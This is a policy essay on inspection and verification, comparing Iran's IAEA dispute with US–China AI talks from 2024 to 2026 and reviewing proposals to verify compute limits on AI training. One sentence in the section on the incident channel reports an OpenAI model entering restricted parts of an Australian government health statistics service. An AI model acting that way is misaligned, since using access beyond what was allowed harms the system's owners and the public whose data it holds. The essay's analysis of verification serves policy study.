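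Iran did not regain sanctions relief by reducing inspectors' access. Talks in 2021 and 2022 on restoring the deal failed. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had wider reasons for attacking, but years of reduced monitoring had made it harder for Iran to show that its nuclear programme was peaceful.

### Strikes and the return of UN sanctions

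During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA and closed the bombed sites to inspectors.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They had offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In September Iran agreed with the IAEA on steps towards new inspections, but the Europeans thought this was too little. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called the sanctions' return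 invalid and refused to recognise it.

The snapback procedure worked as intended, in that Russia and China could not stop it. But Iran had already lost most of the deal's economic benefit in 2018, so the threat gave it little reason to concede. It responded by declaring its September agreement with the IAEA void. The United States had also tried to use the snapback in 2020, but nearly every other Security Council member said it could not because it had left the deal.

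### After the war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while talks were under way. The fighting stopped on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reports that Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and that the parties would discuss a $300 billion reconstruction fund. The United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran would again depend on waivers that a president could withdraw.

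The IAEA and Iran disagreed over inspectors' access almost at once. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the memorandum required it, while Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. The 17 August deadline passed without an agreement.

IAEA chief Rafael Grossi does not accept that Iran can trade inspectors' access for concessions. In October he told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency answered in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

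Iran also has a security reason to refuse inspections. Inspectors would learn where the surviving uranium is, which an attacker would want to know. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is severe here because two governments that want inspectors to return have already bombed the sites.

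Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That stockpile contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with about 7 kilograms in the largest stockpile the 2015 deal allowed. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said it could be enough for ten bombs. The IAEA should check such material every month but has not been able to verify it for a year and a half. In the quarter before its November meeting, the agency inspected only the Bushehr power station, which was undamaged.

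The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back, but the two governments disagree about who should move first. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that talks could resume once Iran was confident that the United States was serious. The IAEA has seen regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps much of the uranium. In June 2025 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant in the same complex. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the first war began, and they still do not know exactly where it is.

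## US–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026: what was offered and refused

The dispute with Iran is about when inspectors may return, whereas American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since May 2024 without announcing any inspections. Their leaders have twice agreed that humans should stay in control of weapons, but have not said how either side would check that the other complies.

The United States could offer China relief from export controls as a side payment for verification access. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. China wants relief because developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run AI systems. So far the United States has sold some of that relief for money rather than trading it for access.

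### Two agendas in Geneva

The US and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame the mismatch between the delegations and say the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

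Both accounts come from researchers in Washington who think export controls do not belong in these talks. Chinese officials had reason to raise the controls, which affected Chinese companies more directly than any other part of American AI policy. According to Singer, Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal that year, under which it would have eased the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments.

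In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither country's commitment depended on the other's. The governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for adopting it.

Verifying that promise would have been very hard. A satellite cannot show whether a person or a computer program would decide to launch a missile. An inspector would have to study the command system itself, and an enemy could use the same knowledge to disable it. This is the most severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The two leaders could do without inspectors mainly because neither had to give up anything he wanted.

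### Chips for a quarter of the revenue

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The licensing rules that followed in January 2026 barred buyers from using the chips for military purposes and required them to have adequate security procedures. The Chinese government did not have to promise anything about AI safety or let anyone into its data centres.

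The United States had eased the restriction that Chinese officials complained about in Geneva, and had asked for money in return rather than verification access. With North Korea, it had provided food and was allowed to visit a suspect site.

By late 2026 the H200 looked less useful as a US concession. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing may be discouraging purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers, so the lack of orders does not prove that the chip is worth little to China. But a government that does not want its companies to buy a chip is unlikely to admit inspectors in exchange for the right to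 buy it. Newer chips would be more tempting, but the United States is less willing to sell them.

### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the return to official talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. The group later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

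Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's summary of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said that the summit had put the subject into a more pragmatic framework.

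The United States might also have bargained with access to American models, but on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep Chinese access to such models off the agenda, and quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea of such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

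### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi's return visit, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York on 20 September. They also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

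The two governments published nearly identical texts after the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. It set the next exchange for "by November 2026" and added a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside it, uses "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November". Both passages are a few sentences long, and neither sets a limit on AI or mentions verification.

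The text does not define an incident or specify what a government must report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* on the day of publication. A government would have to learn of an incident involving one of its own models, judge it serious enough to report, and choose how much to disclose. The other government would have no way to check the warning or learn of unreported incidents.

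A warning can also reveal what the sender's models can do and how well it controls them. Each government therefore has a reason to stay silent, unless it fears that the other will discover the incident and mistake it for an attack. The exchange may also be less equal than it looks, because Beijing can read about some American incidents without any channel, much as Moscow once learned about American forces from newspapers. OpenAI, for example, has publicly disclosed that one of its models entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June.

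A channel may also fail when governments need it most. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now researches AI safety, recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

In September, Xi Jinping sounded more willing than Donald Trump to accept limits on AI. Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios,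 said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But Xi committed China to nothing specific, and as with Gorbachev's offers of 1987, only a draft agreement would show how serious he was.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Exchanging best practices would fall short of verification, since a government can explain how it tests models without showing anyone the models or the results.

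On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Chinese state news agency, says Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations.

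On 20 November Bessent added that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no *major* military operation should start without a human. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the attack satisfies the second version but arguably not the first. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

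Either version of the pledge would be hard to verify. A drone looks the same whether or not its software waits for a person's approval, and a government could change the software after an inspector left. Inspectors counted missiles under the INF Treaty, but to check this pledge they would need to see computer code and records of combat decisions.

It is unclear whether the standing dialogue met in November. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and Bessent's remarks afterwards were about what the two presidents had agreed. There is no public sign that the presidents discussed verification. Officials may have raised it in private, but with no agreed limit on AI, they would have had little to verify.

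### The dispute over "chips for safety"

Singer argues that Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026, as it did in 2024. He thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable, and proposes instead a narrow conversation about extreme risks that both governments have their own reasons to manage. He notes that China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said that its results resembled his company's.

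MacCarthy and Schonander go further and oppose conditions of any kind. They favor a "parallel" approach, taken from Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. Each government shares its methods and adopts safeguards because it finds them useful, and neither makes its own testing depend on what the other does. They reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for restricting its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also say Washington should not use the safety talks to hold Chinese AI back, and that export controls should be discussed, if at all, in a separate forum.

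Some Americans want more from the talks but would still keep chip export controls out of them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American AI. He would also tighten the export controls. This asks a lot of China, which would get only the American limits in return for limiting its own AI, while facing tighter restrictions on chips.

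Chinese officials in effect asked for linkage in Geneva, and some researchers have proposed offering China chips or access to models in exchange for AI restraint. The case for linkage is reasonable. The United States already sells some advanced chips to China, so it could ask for more in return than a share of the price. Chips are shipped over time, as Russian uranium was, so Washington could make each batch depend on the results of the last inspection. China also has less reason to accept intrusive checks if it gets nothing for them.

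Trading chips for safety measures has three problems. Chips increase the capability that the agreement is supposed to limit, which was not true of the oil North Korea received. They also keep working for years after delivery, so the only remaining leverage would be future shipments, repairs and software updates. And once safety measures can be traded for concessions, a government may delay measures it would have taken anyway so that it can bargain with them, and Schelling's warning about extortion applies to this.

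China could also doubt that the United States would deliver the concessions it promised. Washington loosened the controls in December 2025 and tightened them in November 2026, and some members of Congress want to write stricter limits into law. Iran had relied on presidential waivers of US sanctions under the nuclear deal, and it lost that relief when President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

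Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. For sharing test methods or warning of accidents, Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, is probably right that concessions are unnecessary and might do harm. But parallel action gives China no reason to do something it dislikes, such as letting foreigners monitor its data centres. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this, since they do not want the dialogue to aim at a treaty or even at shared norms. Anyone who wants a verified limit on AI needs to give China some other reason to agree.

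It may also be hard to keep export controls separate from the AI dialogue. Kimmel says export controls already have a place in the economic talks and should stay there. But in September the AI dialogue was part of those talks, and Bessent led the American side on both subjects. Either government could link the two without announcing it.

### Chinese objections

The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing approved of the new dialogue. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries would use it to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). China objects to the export controls, which it says hold back its companies, and it suspects that American talk of safety is also meant to hold them back.

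Kimmel cites a recent article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced AI, Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering meant to give America the advantage. Trump, by contrast, had called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

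Beijing has reason to suspect that a safety agreement would limit what Chinese AI can do, because Washington restricts chips partly for that purpose. China would resist pressure over open-source models for the same reason. Almost all Chinese models are open source, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any such demand as a hidden attempt to make them less competitive.

Chinese commentators also doubt that the controls give Washington much to bargain with. Asia Times (2026) summarises their view that further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and that Washington sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent disagrees, saying that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". Relief from the controls could remain valuable to China for a long time if he is right, but it is worth less every year if the commentators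 are.

There is less direct evidence of what Beijing thinks about inspections, and most of it comes from Americans. Kimmel judges that China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and may see ambitious deals as a covert way to contain its rise. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. The same limit would affect the two countries differently. If both agreed to train no model larger than today's largest, for instance, the country that was ahead could keep its lead.

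The two countries may also mean different things by the same words. In July Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel notes that such words can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreigners.

Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less progress than people who study AI risk.

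### Concessions without access

The two governments have exchanged promises several times since 2024. The table lists the main steps on AI.

| Date | Step | Given in return | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same promise | None announced |
| December 2025 | US allows licensed sales of H200 chips | 25% of the revenue | Conditions on buyers only |
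| September 2026 | Warnings of serious AI incidents | The same promise | None; each government decides what to report |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | The same promise, by Bessent's account | None announced |

The chip licences are the only one-sided concession in the table, and the only one for which China might have given access in return. China also made concessions at the September summit. The White House said that China had agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China also put export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl. Both concessions were part of the talks on trade and drugs, and Washington did not ask for access to Chinese AI facilities then either.

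American fears about what access might expose are fairly clear. Singer warns that even an exchange about testing could reveal companies' intellectual property or national security information. He would bar American experts from explaining how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, or from sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. An inspector inside an American laboratory could learn much more than such an exchange would reveal. Washington also complains that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones, so it would worry that visitors had come to copy.

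China has said less about its own secrets. A visit to a data centre could hurt China even if it was keeping every promise it had made about AI. If its chips are as far behind as Bessent thinks, counting them would expose a weakness, as Khrushchev feared inspections would in 1963. If they are better than he thinks, inspectors would show Washington that its export controls were failing, which might lead it to tighten them.

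## Proposals for step-by-step, mutual verification of AI limits

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on any AI limit that an inspector could check, but researchers have proposed several, along with ways for each country to check the other. Most of the proposals concern computing power, or compute, because inspectors can find and count AI chips, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

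### What an inspector would need to see

Developers train an AI model by processing vast amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They measure the size of a training run by its total arithmetic operations. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100s 90 days. The chips would cost around $1 billion at 2025 prices. An installation of that size needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so other countries have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

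*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's work into two parts. Inspectors must check the computing a country declares by confirming which models, data and code the chips actually ran. They must also rule out undeclared computing by accounting for all the chip time in known data centres and looking for hidden ones.

The same evidence contains secrets. Daley points out that a monitor could learn from it how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are even more sensitive, because anyone who copies them has the model.

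A recent inspection at Anthropic shows how much of the useful evidence is secret. In October 2026 METR, an American evaluation group, studied how far AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese inspector would report to a government that supports some of those developers.

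### Exchanges of advice and company records

The least intrusive proposals require no limits on AI and no access to sites. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share selected information about new threats and about ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Like the alert system for AI incidents that the two governments discussed in September, this requires each side to trust what the other chooses to tell it. Governments could start at once, but the exchange would not automatically lead to further steps.

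In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not yet exist. They asked for the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. The think tank IFP assessed the request in August, when it had over 1,300 signatures, and recommended that countries with national AI institutes develop verification capacity together.

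Several proposals since then begin with the companies' own records, so no foreign inspector has to enter a data centre. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and publish how it divides its chips between uses. In the paper's example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of chips it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20% and uses more of them to serve customers. Dean and Larsen think ordinary logs would be too easy to falsify, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

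OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of step in November. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. The next step would therefore depend on progress in safety research, which rival governments would find hard to use as a trigger because they would have to agree on how much understanding is enough.

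### Warnings about large training runs

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and ban undeclared ones. Both countries could keep developing AI, and would mainly give up the chance to surprise each other.

Laboratories and data centre operators would have to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive limited reports of chip use and compare them with lists of chips. It could ask for managed access when the evidence pointed to a violation, rather than on a fixed timetable. Daley wants the checks to take place during training. If inspectors discover a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to warn the other country.

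His main worry is that better monitoring may make agreement harder. Even harmless-looking reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. AI will make such inferences easier, and a rival can store today's data to analyse years later. The inspected country therefore provides less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

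The earlier example of seven inspections, which left the host with an overall loss of 12, shows how this could happen. Suppose better software reduces the number of inspections needed to five, but each now reveals enough to harm the host by 6 instead of 3. The host's overall loss rises to 21, more than the other side could offset. If each inspection harms the host by only 4, the overall loss falls to 11 and the better software helps.

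Daley does not measure which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how the monitoring equipment works. He asks for "filterability", meaning the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but he thinks no one has shown that a whole verification system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

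He also proposes that experts from both countries test equipment together before their governments settle on positions. Scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. An AI version would need short cycles and could begin with each country running its own tests in parallel.

### Checks that reveal only the answer

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) for the Safe AI Forum. The paper examines how to turn a general commitment into a concrete claim that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Measures from other proposals seem to fit these headings. Audits and interviews are forms of oversight, repeating a calculation can prove what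 a chip did, and monitoring devices can become part of a data centre's infrastructure.

Shih and colleagues say that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Their paper is useful partly because it shows that some Chinese researchers are willing to discuss AI inspections in public with foreign colleagues.

A proof would ideally tell the inspecting side whether a claim is true and nothing else. Several research groups want to do this by repeating small parts of a computation. In outline, the check could work as follows:

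1. A device on the cables between chips records short digital fingerprints of the data that passes through.
2. The owner declares what the chips were doing and keeps the code and data.
3. Inspectors choose some moments at random.
4. The owner loads the code and data for those moments into a small computing cluster that both sides have secured.
5. The cluster repeats the calculation, reports only whether the result matches the fingerprint, and erases the data.

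The owner cannot change its account later, because the fingerprints already exist, and it does not know which moments inspectors will choose. If it lies about 2% of the running time, 100 random checks have an 87% chance of catching at least one lie. The method resembles the way American monitors measured Russian weapons uranium without opening the containers. It would make access less burdensome for the host, so the host could accept more checks.

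*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), proposes a larger version. Countries would install special verification hardware in their data centres. They would also build a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, which would run the checks without showing either country the other's secrets. Harack and colleagues think nobody could verify rules for computing in data centres today, but governments could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then.

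Their conclusion is more convincing because they assume conditions that make verification harder. They suppose that developers can spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. But both countries would still have to trust the joint data centre, and a hidden flaw could give one of them the other's models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

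Baker and colleagues would rely less on any one device. Their scheme has six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protected ways for staff to report violations
- interviews with staff
- each country's own intelligence

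The scheme can be used to verify many rules, such as a cap on training or a requirement to test a model before release. Governments could introduce the last three layers fairly soon. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers develop them much further. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, three layers together would have a 66% chance of catching it, and six would have an 88% chance. In practice, the human layers may fail together, since a government that can silence its whistleblowers can also prepare its staff for interviews.

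Engineers have begun to build some of the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own trial of repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia chips, though the firm has a commercial interest in the field. The startup Lucid Computing is testing other methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures. Tests on a few racks don't show that the methods would work on tens of thousands of chips in a rival's data centre.

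Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with more physical access can often do without verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. A country that signs soon may therefore have to admit more people than one that waits for better tools. A phased agreement would then start with intrusive visits and make them less frequent over time, as the INF Treaty did.

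### A draft treaty with joint and separate inspectors

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computing as the ban would allow.

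The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the monitored range and five years to reach the banned one. Intelligence services and police would help find existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Devices in the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

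The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the limits and the verification. Each country would also carry out its own checks, which would reduce the need to trust the joint body but bring each country's intelligence services closer to the other's most valuable computers.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and moving to more demanding steps as political support grows. They believe the full treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and that the treaty would end the American lead in AI and might expose sensitive information.

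### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is fictitious. Two rival countries each have computing power equal to a million H100s, spread over 20 data centres of similar size. They agree to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each step lasts a year, and the next begins only if neither side has an unresolved complaint about the last.

| Step | Access each side grants | What the access reveals | What a cheat could still hide |
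|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: declarations | Lists of data centres, chips and planned large training runs | Total capacity and the location of each declared site | Chips missing from the list and false descriptions of runs |
| Year 2: chip counts | Visits to ten sites chosen by the other side | Types of chip, layout of the sites and signs of shortages | Chips at secret sites and what the counted chips are doing |
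| Year 3: checks on training runs | Records of chip use and random repeated calculations | Timing and size of runs, and anything that leaks from the joint cluster | A run on secret chips or in unexplained chip time |

The declarations reveal little if each country already knows roughly where the other's large data centres are. Each can check the other's list against satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. A false list also gives inspectors specific claims to disprove in the second year.

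Suppose a country declares all its chips but has moved some from two of its 20 sites to a secret one. If inspectors choose ten sites at random, they have a 76% chance of visiting at least one of the two, compared with 45% if they choose five. But chips that a country smuggled in before the agreement and never declared would not be missing from any site. About 32,000 of them, or 3% of the country's declared total, could complete a forbidden run in 90 days.

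The third step needs very accurate accounting. In 90 days a million H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 31 training runs at the limit. If audits left 6% of this unexplained, the country could have trained a model with almost twice the computation the agreement allows, even if the rest of the records were perfect. Inspectors would have to account for nearly 97% of the chip time to rule out even one violation. Dean and Larsen's 6% would be good enough for their purpose of seeing whether a company has moved a large share of its chips away from research.

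A cheat would find unexplained chip time harder to use if it were scattered over many sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding to the difficulty by limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, the 128 chips in a group could exchange data quickly with each other, but the group's link to the outside would carry only enough data to answer users' questions. The groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

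Another weakness of the schedule is that each country must obey the limit for two years before the other can check its training runs. The parties could instead begin by requiring each country to declare large runs, as in Daley's proposal, and apply the limit only when the checks work. Neither side would then have to obey the limit without being able to check the other, but development would continue at full speed until then.

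### Compute limits that weaken every year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to the illustrative limit.

| Years since signing | Operations needed to match the largest model allowed at the start | H100s needed to do this in 90 days |
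|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

When the checks on training runs begin, after two years, 3,600 chips can do what once took 32,000. To find a secret run of that kind, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the declared chip time instead of 97%. The limit would also allow much more capable models than it did at signing, while remaining legally intact. A hidden stock of chips can become more useful as algorithms improve, whereas hidden SS-20 missiles became less reliable with age.

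The problem became more pressing on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic published details of its training. Most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train Claude, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ might miss capable models, and that since June Anthropic had recommended that regulators use 10²⁵.

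In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One example is Plan A, a proposed US–China deal that would make all use of computing power visible to governments. It would also make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, secret projects become easier. A commenter replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have needed more computing power, and that the danger depends on how much the most harmful abilities require. The reply is fair, but it concerns how long a given threshold remains useful, and nobody in the exchange argued that a fixed threshold would last.

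The parties could write an automatic reduction into the agreement, such as cutting the limit to a third every year. But algorithmic progress is irregular. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A falling limit would also bring more companies and ordinary research under inspection. Neither side could easily check the right rate of reduction, because each might be hiding its best algorithms. Outsiders had misjudged even how much computing Anthropic used until it chose to publish its figures.

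Somebody would also have to decide when to change the limit. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 critique of Plan A, objects that the plan details how to make computing visible but has no decision procedures. A two-member Executive Council could make these decisions, but either country could presumably block a reduction that hurt it more than its rival.

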